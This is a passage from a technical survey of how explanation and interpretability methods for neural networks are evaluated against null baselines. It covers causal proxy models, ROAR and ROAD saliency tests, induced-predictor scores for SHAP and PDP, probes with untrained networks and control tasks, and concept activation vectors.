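Wu and colleagues say that both nulls "fail catastrophically", which is fair when their L2 error is compared with the trained proxy's. On BERT, the nulls have errors of 0.80 and 0.81, while the proxy's is 0.45. The gap is narrower on the LSTM (0.73 and 0.82 against 0.54) but still far larger than the variation between training runs.

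They also describe the trained proxy with a random source review as failing on every metric. That is too strong, because on BERT its L2 error equals the best earlier score of 0.74 and its cosine distance is better than any earlier one.

The verdict is also harder to defend if the nulls are compared with earlier methods. Used as its own proxy, the black-box LSTM has the same L2 error as the S-Learner, 0.73, though the S-Learner is better on the other two measures. An explainer that predicts no effect might have almost the same L2 error. CausaLM, one of the methods that Abraham and colleagues tested, gives a rough estimate of that baseline. It trains a second model to ignore a concept and compares the two models' outputs. On the LSTM, its L2 error and norm difference were both 0.76 and its cosine distance was 1.00, as expected of an explainer that predicts almost no effect. If the mean effect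 on the LSTM is about 0.76, the black box and the S-Learner both improved on predicting no effect by only 0.03.

The results for RoBERTa are similar. The black box's own scores put the mean effect at about 0.84, which is therefore the approximate L2 error of always predicting no effect. The errors of the seven earlier methods were 0.78, 0.83, 0.84, 0.85, 0.86, 0.90 and 1.24, so only the S-Learner, at 0.78, was clearly better than that baseline. This is partly because predicting a large effect in the wrong direction adds heavily to L2 error, so a method that predicts only small effects can beat one that is more informative but less accurate. Still, someone who wanted to know how much a change in service would move the rating would have learned little from most of these methods.

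The nulls therefore change how we should read the earlier methods' scores more than the proxy's. The trained proxy's advantage is large enough to hold on all three measures. The earlier methods' published scores of 0.59 or 0.80 looked like moderate success only because nobody had reported what an uninformed explainer would score with the same formula.

### When the black box does explain itself

The black box failed when Wu and colleagues made the change inside it. It does much better if the change is made in the text. They had GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, rewrite each review according to the description of the edit, with six human edits as examples. They then ran the untouched black box on the result:

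ê = N(GPT-3's rewrite of x) − N(x)

| Black box | Error | GPT-3 rewrite, untouched black box | Trained proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | L2 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| | cosine | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| | norm difference | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| GPT-2 | L2 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| | cosine | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| | norm difference | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| LSTM | L2 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| | cosine | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| | norm difference | 0.30 | 0.36 |

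With a good rewrite, the original model N matches the trained proxy on two of the black boxes and beats it on the third. This is not surprising, since the benchmark defines the true effect by running N on a human rewrite, which GPT-3 imitates. When GPT-3's prompt contained matched real reviews as examples instead of human edits, the L2 error on the LSTM rose from 0.49 to 0.76, about the same as predicting no effect.

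Wu and colleagues object to the GPT-3 method on practical grounds, because it needs a call to a large model for every explanation and about 4,000 rewrites cost them roughly $50. That objection is weaker now that language models are cheaper and write better. The proxy still has the advantage that a working slice also shows where in the network the information about a concept is, whereas a rewrite shows only how the output changes.

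The trained proxy can also explain itself. Its ordinary predictions are about as accurate as the black box's (with RoBERTa, a macro-F1 of 0.71 against 0.70), so Wu and colleagues suggest using it in place of the black box. They tested this by measuring the true effects on the proxy instead of on the black box. The L2 error fell from 0.47 to 0.37 for RoBERTa and from 0.54 to 0.42 for the LSTM. A network can therefore explain its own behaviour well if it has been trained to represent each concept in a known place. But these explanations describe the proxy, so they don't help someone who has to account for decisions the black box has already made.

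### Later scores without a null

Wu and colleagues' method requires labels for every concept, and in practice some will be missing. *MCCE* (Gao and Chen, 2024) shows that a missing concept can bias the estimated effects of the others. If reviewers who like the food also tend to like the service, but service is unlabelled, a linear model's estimate of the effect of food will include some of the effect of service.

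Their remedy is to add pseudo-concepts, which are meant to stand in for whatever the labels leave out. Let C be a table with one row for each review and one column for each labelled concept value, and let H be a table of activations from a language model that has read the same reviews. The pseudo-concepts are the part of H that no linear combination of the labels can reproduce:

C_pseudo = (I − C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ) H

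A linear model then predicts the black box's output from the labels and the pseudo-concepts together. MCCE explains an edit by changing one label and leaving the text unchanged. Without the pseudo-concepts, MCCE reduces to a version of the S-Learner.

Gao and Chen tested MCCE on CEBaB with one or two of the four concepts withheld. The table gives the results for BERT with two concepts withheld. The proxy here is the simpler kind, which appends a token to the review.

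| Method | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched real review | 1.52 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| S-Learner | 1.29 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Causal proxy model | 1.01 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| MCCE | 1.02 | 0.56 | 0.66 |

MCCE performs about as well as the proxy, even though it isn't trained on edited reviews. On Llama 3, a newer and larger language model, it did better on cosine distance (0.50 against 0.55) and norm difference (0.52 against 0.58).

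These numbers cannot be compared with Wu and colleagues'. For the matched review, the shared term cancels, so the L2 error is the distance between two outputs of the black box. Two lists of probabilities can be at most √2 (about 1.41) apart, so an average of 1.52 is impossible if the outputs are probabilities. Gao and Chen probably used the raw scores that a network computes before converting them to probabilities, since they refer to these in their derivation. Their S-Learner also differs from the original. It subtracts the black box's actual output N(x) instead of the regression's estimate, so it has the shared term too.

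The chance levels from the earlier experiments don't carry over to this scale, and Gao and Chen did not measure new ones. Their comparison doesn't include a random-weight proxy, the untouched black box or an explainer that predicts zero. MCCE's lead over the S-Learner suggests that the pseudo-concepts help, but a cosine distance of 0.56 could be well below chance level or close to it. Gao and Chen could also have tested the pseudo-concepts against a null baseline by taking H from a randomly initialised language model. Because random networks preserve a good deal of information about their inputs, that comparison would have shown how much of the improvement depends on what the language model had learned.

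## Do explanations beat scrambled explanations and the model's own predictions?

A researcher can replace only the explanation, for example with a random ranking of pixels or a scrambled curve, instead of randomising a network or using the black box as a proxy.

### Random rankings in remove-and-retrain tests

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced ROAR (remove and retrain), the best-known early test of this kind, in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a ResNet-50, computed a saliency map for every training and test image, and replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the dataset's average colour. They then trained a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measured its accuracy on the altered test images. If a map marks the pixels with the relevant information, accuracy should fall sharply.

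The retraining takes a lot of compute, but without it the test is hard to interpret, since a network may fail on painted-over images only because it wasn't trained on any. When Hooker and colleagues painted over a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A retrained network still reached 63.53%, so most of the drop came from the images being unfamiliar to the original network.

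They used a random ranking of the pixels and an edge detector as null baselines, since neither depends on the network. The table shows the retrained networks' accuracy (in %) with 90% of the pixels removed, where lower accuracy is better for the explanation method. Birdsnap contains photographs of birds, and Food 101 contains photographs of dishes.

| Ranking used | Birdsnap | Food 101 | ImageNet |
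|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.12 | 68.37 | 63.53 |
| Edge detector | 44.33 | 69.58 | 65.94 |
| Gradient | 56.08 | 78.36 | 66.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | 60.30 | 80.87 | 68.20 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 59.76 | 75.69 | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (gradient) | 12.40 | 8.34 | 11.09 |
| VarGrad (gradient) | 9.23 | 15.69 | 10.41 |

The three basic methods did worse than random guessing, and averaging noisy maps with ordinary SmoothGrad mostly did not help. The only variants that clearly beat the nulls were SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each noisy map before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the maps instead of their mean.

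The basic maps did worse than random partly because Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by their signed values, which put a pixel with a large negative gradient last even though the network was sensitive to it. When they squared the maps, which ranks pixels by magnitude, all three methods did slightly better than random.

They also acknowledged that ROAR can miss important pixels if other pixels carry the same information, since accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. ROAR also tests a retrained network rather than the one the maps explain.

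### What the random ranking left out

Randomly scattered pixels turned out to be an imperfect negative control, because two biases affect real saliency maps but not them.

One is that the shape of the painted-over area can reveal the class. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map marks the object, so the paint is always on the object's side, and a retrained network can read the answer from the paint. Its accuracy stays high, which makes the good map look bad. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, separate this leak from what ROAR is meant to measure. Let C be the class, M the mask (which pixels the map removes) and x′ the altered image, and let I be mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another:

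I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side limits the accuracy a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels, and the second is the class information in the mask. The last term can offset the second, but it is zero if the mask is visible in the altered image, as it is with a fixed fill colour.

Masks can leak a lot of information about the class. On CIFAR-10, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, with no pixel values. With masks from a SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. A random mask reveals nothing about the class, so this leak counts against real methods but not against the random baseline.

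They replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the mask harder to detect. They ranked eight methods by removing the most important pixels first, then again by removing the least important first. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.01 with the fixed colour and 0.61 with the new fill. The new fill also moved the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients from worst to best of four methods when the most important pixels were removed first. SmoothGrad's poor results in ROAR may therefore be due in large part to the fill colour, though this experiment used smaller images than Hooker and colleagues did.

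With the new fill, retraining hardly changes the rankings, so Rong and colleagues skip it and call their method ROAD (remove and debias). ROAD took 33 seconds per explanation method, compared with more than an hour for ROAR. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that averaging neighbours makes sense only for images.

The other bias favours blurry maps. Removing scattered pixels does little damage because the neighbours of each missing pixel remain, whereas removing a solid block can remove a whole bird. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two nulls that contain no information about the network on CUB-200, another dataset of bird photographs. With 90% of the area removed, retrained networks reached 62% accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered at random and 5% when they formed one randomly placed rectangle.

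Song and colleagues then blurred real saliency maps. Blurring uses only the map, so by the data processing inequality it cannot add information about the network. Yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. Many of the improvements were small, and blurring had no clear effect on GradCAM maps, which are already blurry. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already found that smoothing its own method's maps brought their ROAR score level with GradCAM's.

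In a two-pixel example from Song and colleagues, maps lose all their information about the networks they explain and still score better. The label depends only on pixel 1. Some networks' maps mark pixel 1 and others mark pixel 2, so each map carries information about its network. Replacing every map with one that always marks pixel 1 removes this information, but the score improves because removing the marked pixel now always destroys the label.

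Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tend to remove whole objects, while the other methods remove pixels spread over the image. Some of these two methods' large lead over removing scattered pixels could therefore come from the shape of what they remove. ROAR did not include a baseline that removes a random block of pixels, so we can't tell how much.

### Turning an explanation into a predictor

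In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (September 2026), Selbæk and Hammer argue that an explanation of how a model uses its features should let us predict the model's output. To test an explanation without removing anything, they build a predictor from the explanation alone and evaluate it on data used neither to train the model nor to produce the explanation.

They study four explanation methods on tables of records instead of images. For a model that predicts a wine's quality from measurements such as its alcohol content, a partial dependence plot (PDP) sets every wine in the data to 9% alcohol, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for 10%, 11% and so on to draw a curve. This can create wines that could not exist, because alcohol is related to other measurements. Accumulated local effects (ALE) avoid this by measuring how the prediction changes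 around 9% using only wines that already have about 9% alcohol, then adding up such changes along the alcohol scale.

SHAP explains one prediction at a time. It assigns each feature a share of the difference between that prediction and the model's average prediction, using a rule from game theory called the Shapley value. LIME fits the same kind of linear model as in the music example, this time to altered copies of one record.

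PDP and ALE already supply a curve cⱼ for each feature. For SHAP and LIME, Selbæk and Hammer sort the records into 20 bins by the value of a feature, average the feature's attributions in each bin, and join the averages into a curve. The predictor reads one value off each curve and adds them up:

g(x) = c₀ + c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + … + cₚ(xₚ)

Only the constant c₀ is adjusted to the data. The score measures how well g reproduces the black box f:

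R² = 1 − (mean of (f − g)²) / (variance of f)

A perfect copy scores 1, and a predictor that always gives the average prediction scores 0. The main comparison covers 13 real datasets and four families of model (random forests, gradient boosting, a small neural network and a support vector machine), each with 20 random splits into training and test data. The study left out another dataset because partial dependence (PDP) did so badly on one model there that its score dominated the averages. This omission probably makes PDP look a little better.

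### Scrambled curves

The permuted null shuffles the values along each curve. If a curve gives high-alcohol wines +0.5 and low-alcohol wines −0.5, the shuffled version keeps the same values but may assign them to the wrong wines. Another null replaces the curve with random noise of the same amplitude.

| Method | Intact | Permuted | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDP | 0.702 | −0.654 | −0.617 |
| ALE | 0.713 | −0.741 | −0.693 |
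| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | −0.380 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | −0.196 |

Every method collapses to below zero, so the score does depend on what the curves say. Smaller amounts of noise lowered it gradually.

LIME falls by about 0.76 and ALE by about 1.45, but this does not mean that LIME's curves held half as much information. If a scrambled predictor is unrelated to the model and has the same average, its errors have variance Var(f) + Var(g), so its score is:

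R² = 1 − (Var(f) + Var(g)) / Var(f) = −Var(g) / Var(f)

The null's score therefore measures how much the scrambled predictions vary. By this formula, LIME's vary about a fifth as much as the model's, and ALE's about three quarters as much. LIME's fitting procedure shrinks its coefficients towards zero, which flattens its curves, and a flat curve adds little error when it is wrong. When Selbæk and Hammer rescaled each curve by a fitted coefficient, LIME's intact score rose from 0.540 to 0.762, because much of the information had been there at the wrong scale.

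### A control with no attributions in it

Almost any rough account of which wines the model rates highly would beat a scrambled curve. Selbæk and Hammer's other control is much harder to beat. They introduced it to check whether binning gives SHAP and LIME an unfair advantage. It sorts the records into the same bins but averages the black box's predictions in each bin instead of the attributions. At each alcohol level, the alcohol curve then gives the average prediction for wines with about that much alcohol.

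Adding these curves can count the same effect twice. If strong wines tend to be less dense, for example, the alcohol and density curves both include the same difference in predicted quality. The comparison therefore uses fitted coefficients for every method. The p-values are for differences from the control across the 13 datasets.

| Source of the curves | R² | Lead over control | p |
|---|---|---|---|
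| Black box's predictions, binned (control) | 0.781 | | |
| PDP | 0.805 | 0.024 | 0.011 |
| ALE | 0.806 | 0.025 | 0.082 |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.042 | 0.001 |

The gaps are small. SHAP removes about a fifth of the error that the control leaves, and PDP removes about a tenth. ALE's average lead is as large as PDP's, but it varies more between datasets and is not significant at the usual 0.05 level. LIME scores 0.762 under the same procedure, which is below the control's score, but Selbæk and Hammer left it out of this comparison and say that every explanation method beats the control.

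The control shows that binning alone doesn't reproduce SHAP's score, which is what it was designed to test. But an R² of 0.82 should look less impressive to someone choosing a method, because simply tabulating the model's outputs gives 0.78. That tabulation is itself a crude explanation, though. It shows which wines the model rates highly, but not whether alcohol or something related to alcohol is responsible. PDP, ALE and SHAP try to separate these possibilities, and a score for reproducing predictions barely reflects this.

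SHAP's advantage over the other methods is also smaller than it appears in the first table. It leads PDP by 0.096 with unit coefficients but by only 0.018 with fitted ones, so most of its lead came from the scale of the curves. Selbæk and Hammer prove that if the features are independent, summing the PDP curves gives the best possible additive summary of the model. On artificial data with independent features, SHAP was 0.005 behind PDP.

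They also scored the predictors against real outcomes in the classification datasets, using the area under the ROC curve, where guessing gives 0.5. The black boxes averaged 0.917, SHAP 0.895 and PDP 0.890. A linear model fitted directly to the raw features reached 0.883, ahead of ALE (0.870) and LIME (0.845). *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) found that a close imitation of a model can still predict real outcomes less accurately than an ordinary linear regression. On medical insurance costs, a linear imitation of a neural network matched the network's outputs with an R² of 0.92 but predicted the actual costs with an R² of only 0.67, compared with 0.78 for the ordinary regression.

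### How SHAP values can cancel out

One way to predict the output for a new record from SHAP values is to add up the values for each training record, average these sums with more weight on the records closest to the new one, and add the model's average prediction. Selbæk and Hammer show that the result does not depend on how SHAP divides each prediction among the features.

Let φⱼ(xᵢ) be the SHAP value of feature j for training record i, f̄ the average prediction, and wᵢ weights that add up to 1. The shortcut predicts:

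f̄ + Σᵢ wᵢ Σⱼ φⱼ(xᵢ)

By definition, the SHAP values of a record add up to the difference between its prediction and the average:

Σⱼ φⱼ(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ) − f̄

Substituting this gives:

f̄ + Σᵢ wᵢ (f(xᵢ) − f̄) = f̄ + Σᵢ wᵢ f(xᵢ) − f̄ = Σᵢ wᵢ f(xᵢ)

This leaves a weighted average of the black box's predictions for nearby records. Suppose the average prediction is 50 and the model predicts 70 for one record. Attributions of 15 and 5 to two features add up to the required 20, but so do −100 and 120. Fabricated attributions with the right totals would therefore get the same score as real ones. The shortcut also fits the training records perfectly, because each record is at distance zero from itself and so gets all the weight.

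A null baseline would reveal this problem. Shuffling each record's SHAP values among the features leaves their total unchanged, so the score would stay the same. The binned curves avoid the problem by keeping the features separate. LIME can also use a distance-weighted average without this problem, because its local models have a slope for each feature, and changing the slopes changes their predictions.

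### Scores that prefer a damaged explanation

The same approach can test the scores. If we damage an explanation on purpose, a score that measures its quality should get worse. Selbæk and Hammer added noise to the curves of all four methods, in multiples of each curve's amplitude, and also permuted the curves. They measured the fraction of comparisons in which each score preferred the intact explanation, where chance is 0.5.

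| Score | Noise × 0.5 | Noise × 1 | Noise × 2 | Permuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.940 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| R² of the induced predictor | 0.932 | 0.962 | 0.981 | 0.995 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.957 | 0.959 | 0.961 | 0.956 |
| Infidelity | 0.757 | 0.887 | 0.962 | 0.347 |
| Sparseness | 0.368 | 0.361 | 0.364 | 0.291 |
| Complexity | 0.341 | 0.333 | 0.338 | 0.283 |

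Faithfulness correlation replaces random groups of features with their average values and checks whether the output changes as the attributions predict. It did at least as well as Selbæk and Hammer's score, which they do not claim is better.

Infidelity usually favours the original explanation over a noisy one, but it favours the permuted explanation about two times in three. Selbæk and Hammer attribute this to its dependence on the size of the attributions, which permutation largely preserves. Sparseness and complexity, which both give better scores to explanations that concentrate on a few features, favoured the damaged version in every column, probably because noise tends to inflate a few features at random. Neither is meant to measure faithfulness, so this is a fault only when someone takes a good score as a sign of a good explanation, which is easy to do when a benchmark lists all of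 these scores together.

Max-sensitivity does well here because it measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, and scrambled curves are jagged. That advantage may not hold elsewhere. An explanation that gave the same importance values for every input would get a perfect score. The test may also favour Selbæk and Hammer's score, because that score works on curves and they damaged the curves.

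### Rankings that depend on the replacement value

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) tested whether common scores for image explanations are consistent. It used one small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, four saliency methods and an edge detector. Its main score is the average drop in the network's confidence as up to 100 pixels are replaced one at a time, without retraining.

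When the most important pixels were replaced first, gradient times input ranked highest if the replacement was the average colour, and SHAP ranked highest if it was a random colour. When the least important pixels were replaced first, the order reversed. The edge detector, a null baseline that ignores the network, was then among the best and beat methods that depend on the network. It gives low importance to large areas of even colour, and painting over them removes little that the network uses.

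Tomsett and colleagues also measured whether a score ranks the methods in the same order on every image. They used Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic for agreement between raters:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

An α of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings agree no better than chance. Values below 0.65 are often considered unreliable, and the highest value found was 0.48. Part of that agreement came from the null baseline, an edge detector that reliably ranked near the bottom. Without it, α was 0.37.

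A low α doesn't necessarily mean the score is flawed, because one method might explain some images better and another method others. But choosing a method for future images requires a stable ranking, as *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) argues. Tomsett and colleagues stress that their results come from one network and one dataset, and show only that such scores can be unreliable. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) has since looked for ways to train the network that make the rankings more consistent.

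*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) tested the choice of replacement on a larger scale. The tests used a ResNet-50, more than 15 saliency methods and 11 replacements, including noise, blank colours and shuffled pixels. The paper calls the replacement a baseline, a third use of that word. Its Deletion score replaces the most important pixels first, and the resulting ranking of methods varied greatly with the replacement.

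Even with a linear model, f(x) = w · x + b, the best ranking of pixels depends on how we change them. Setting pixel i to zero changes the output by wᵢxᵢ, so gradient times input gives the best order. Adding random noise ξ to the pixel changes the output by wᵢξ, regardless of the pixel's own value, and Picard and colleagues prove that the plain gradient is then among the best methods. Take two pixels with weights 3 and 1 and values 0.1 and 0.9. The products wᵢxᵢ are 0.3 and 0.9, so the second pixel matters more if we blank it out, while the first matters more if we add noise. Both rankings describe the model correctly, but for different changes to the input.

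The Insertion score, which starts from a fully replaced image and restores the most important pixels first, gave steadier rankings. But about 80% of that score comes from images unlike the network's training data, so it may mostly measure how quickly a method makes the image resemble that data again. Among the existing ways of replacing pixels, those that removed more information also made the images less like the training data.

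Filling the gap with realistic content from a generative model can give a correct map a bad score. Picard and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct map marks the snow, but the generative model may fill the gap with more snow, so the prediction hardly changes. They propose searching for an image that produces almost no activity in the network's last layer before the output, and using its pixels as the replacement. This improved the balance between removing information and keeping the image familiar, but each network needs its own replacement image.

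## Can probes, concept vectors and causal alignments find structure in an untrained network?

Researchers train a probe on labelled examples, so its accuracy depends on what both the probe and the network have learned. Concept vectors and the maps that match a network's activations to the steps of an algorithm have the same problem. A flexible enough explainer can find structure in a network with random weights, and in one case it did so with 100% accuracy.

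### An untrained encoder as a baseline for probes

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) compared how much grammar a network learns from different kinds of training. They trained LSTMs to translate, predict the next word, predict neighbouring sentences or reproduce the input sentence, and then froze the weights. They trained a probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units to predict each word's grammatical label from the network's activations. The null baseline was an LSTM with random weights.

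One set of labels consisted of 45 parts of speech, and the other of 1,327 "supertags", which describe how a word combines with the words around it. Zhang and Bowman also calculated how well a probe could do without any context, by giving each word its most frequent tag in the probe's training data. The table shows the percentage accuracy for the best layer of each LSTM, with different amounts of training data for the probe.

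| Labels | Share of probe's data | Most frequent tag | Untrained LSTM | Best trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 100% | 89.9 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| | 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertags | 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| | 1% | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 |

With all the data, the best trained LSTM beats the most-frequent-tag baseline by 7.1 points on part-of-speech tagging, and the untrained LSTM beats it by 3.9. On supertagging, the margins are 21.5 and 13.8 points. Without the untrained LSTM for comparison, the trained network's entire margin would look like grammar it had learned.

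Some trained networks did worse than the untrained one. The LSTMs trained to reproduce their input never got above 93.1% on parts of speech. A left-to-right language model trained on 63 million sentences reached 84.9% on supertags, slightly below the untrained network's 85.4%. The untrained network processed text in both directions, which helped about as much on this task as all the training did.

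Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was memorising which combinations of neighbouring words go with which tags. A large probe can do this even if the LSTM's weights are random, because the activations at each word retain information about the words nearby. To test this, they trained probes to identify the word a few positions away, choosing from about 1,000 fairly common words. Probes on the untrained LSTM did better than probes on any of the trained ones.

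With 1% of the data, the trained network's lead over the untrained one on parts of speech grows from 3 points to 20. Memorisation needs many examples, which would explain why the untrained network does so badly with so few. The trained networks preserve the identity of neighbouring words less well than the untrained network does, so this information cannot explain their lead.

### Random labels and selectivity

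Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, keep the trained network and replace the labels. Their control task for parts of speech gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn from the same 45 tags as the real task in about the same proportions. The word keeps that tag wherever it appears, so if "run" gets the adverb tag, it counts as an adverb in every sentence.

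These tags have nothing to do with grammar. A probe can predict them only by recognising each word from the activations and memorising its tag. The tag has to stay the same across sentences, because if every occurrence got its own random tag, there would be nothing to carry over to the test sentences and any probe would score at chance. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

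The table shows the results (in %) for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018 with two LSTM layers.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units can memorise an arbitrary tag for nearly every word. It could have learned much of the real tagging the same way, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo itself groups words by part of speech. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer to 10 units, accuracy fell by only 0.1 points on the real tags but by 12 points on the random tags. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is the most popular way to restrain such probes, but it did not help here (selectivity 4.1).

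They also tested probes that find which word each word depends on grammatically. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 92.3% on real grammar and 93.0% on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang used both control tasks, which replace the real tags with random ones, and an untrained LSTM. The LSTM ran on top of ELMo's trained word vectors, so it lacked only what ELMo had learned about context. The scores are for a linear probe, and accuracy on random tags is calculated from the other two columns.

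| Network | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

A probe on ELMo's second layer is hardly more accurate than one on the untrained LSTM. But it has more trouble recognising individual words, so Hewitt and Liang argue that its accuracy must come from something ELMo learned about context. This inference is reasonable but indirect, because selectivity does not show which information the probe used for the real tags.

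In the table, the same linear probe scores 75.7%, 71.2% and 65.2% on random tags, so the control score depends on both the probe's capacity and how easily it can identify a word from the activations. The untrained LSTM's selectivity of 20.6 is far above the 4.5 of the large probe on trained ELMo, presumably because the trained word vectors fed into the LSTM already group similar words. High selectivity may indicate that a representation encodes the property, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, claims, but it doesn't show which part of the network learned the property or whether training was necessary at all.

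Other researchers object to the random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb, whereas a control task gives it the same tag every time. The best model for the control task is therefore a pure memoriser, so the task differs in kind from real tagging. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts the language model itself instead of training a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone, which seems doubtful when the language model itself produces the answer.

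Researchers still use control tasks, and can adapt them to test a particular alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning would recover the right answer when copied into another run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well from a state's position alone. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, which a probe can learn from position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so position can't explain a probe's advantage over this control. All 50 main probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 in area under the ROC curve for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. This is much better evidence than a lead over words with random tags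 would have been, because the control tests the most likely alternative explanation.

### Concept vectors and random concepts

A probe shows that information is present in a network but not that the network uses it. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method that Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, also measures whether the concept affects the output. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, describe how it works. Suppose we want to know whether stripes matter when a network classifies zebras:

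1. Choose a layer, and collect pictures of striped things and a comparison set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and save the activations a at that layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The vector v perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept activation vector.
4. For each zebra picture, calculate how much the zebra score h would change if the activations moved slightly in the direction v:

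S(x) = ∇h(a) · v

5. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive.

For example, if the gradient for one picture is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then S is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, which is positive, so the picture counts towards the score. If S is positive for 90 out of 100 zebra pictures, the TCAV score is 0.9.

A linear classifier will return some direction for any two sets of pictures, even if neither has a theme, and this direction will also have a TCAV score. As a null, the researcher therefore trains vectors for fake concepts made up of random pictures. The researcher also trains the vector for a real concept, such as stripes, several times with different comparison sets. If a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two groups of scores, the researcher discards the concept.

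This null can rule out an arbitrary concept, but it doesn't test whether an untrained network would give the same result. It may be too weak, as the last layer before the class scores shows. The zebra score at that layer is w · a plus a constant, so the gradient is w for every picture and S(x) is always w · v. S(x) therefore has the same sign for all zebra pictures, and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1.

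Now suppose the weights are random. Random filters still respond to texture, as earlier sections described, so a linear classifier can probably separate striped pictures from others. Different comparison sets should give similar directions v, because the striped pictures are the same each time. Their dot products with the random vector w will then usually have the same sign, so the score for stripes will be 1 in nearly every run or 0 in nearly every run. The fake concepts have unrelated directions, so their scores will be a mixture of 0s and 1s. The test could therefore easily show a significant effect of stripes on the zebra score, even though the network is untrained.

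This finding would be correct in a sense, since moving the activations towards stripes would change the score. But it would not be evidence that the network had learned anything about zebras. To support that claim, a researcher would also have to run TCAV on untrained copies of the network, as *PhysSAE* did in its search for physical quantities.

Nor does the comparison with random concepts show that v represents only the concept in its label. Nicolson and colleagues study three ways in which a concept vector can mislead:

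- A vector can be entangled with another concept, for example if one trained on striped things also responds to red ones.
- It can depend on position, and represent stripes on the right of the picture instead of stripes in general.
- Vectors for the same concept in two layers can have different effects on the output.

In all three cases the vector is not arbitrary, so it can pass the significance test and still be misinterpreted. When Nicolson and colleagues checked a published use of concept vectors in skin-cancer diagnosis, they found that entanglement made the results uninterpretable and that the choice of comparison pictures substantially changed what a vector meant. They recommend computing vectors for several layers, checking that related concepts have the expected similarities, and visualising how a vector depends on position. They also built Elements, a synthetic dataset in which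 researchers set the relationship between concepts and classes, so they know the right answer in advance.

### When meaningless concepts are enough

A concept bottleneck model scores the input for each concept on a list, such as "has stripes" or "has hooves", and then predicts the class from these scores alone. If there are enough concepts, random ones can predict the class just as well, so this design doesn't guarantee that the concepts explain the prediction.

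Suppose a network describes each picture with two activations, a₁ and a₂, and the best classifier uses the score 5a₁ + 3a₂. We replace the list of concepts with two random directions:

c₁ = a₁ + 2a₂

c₂ = 3a₁ − a₂

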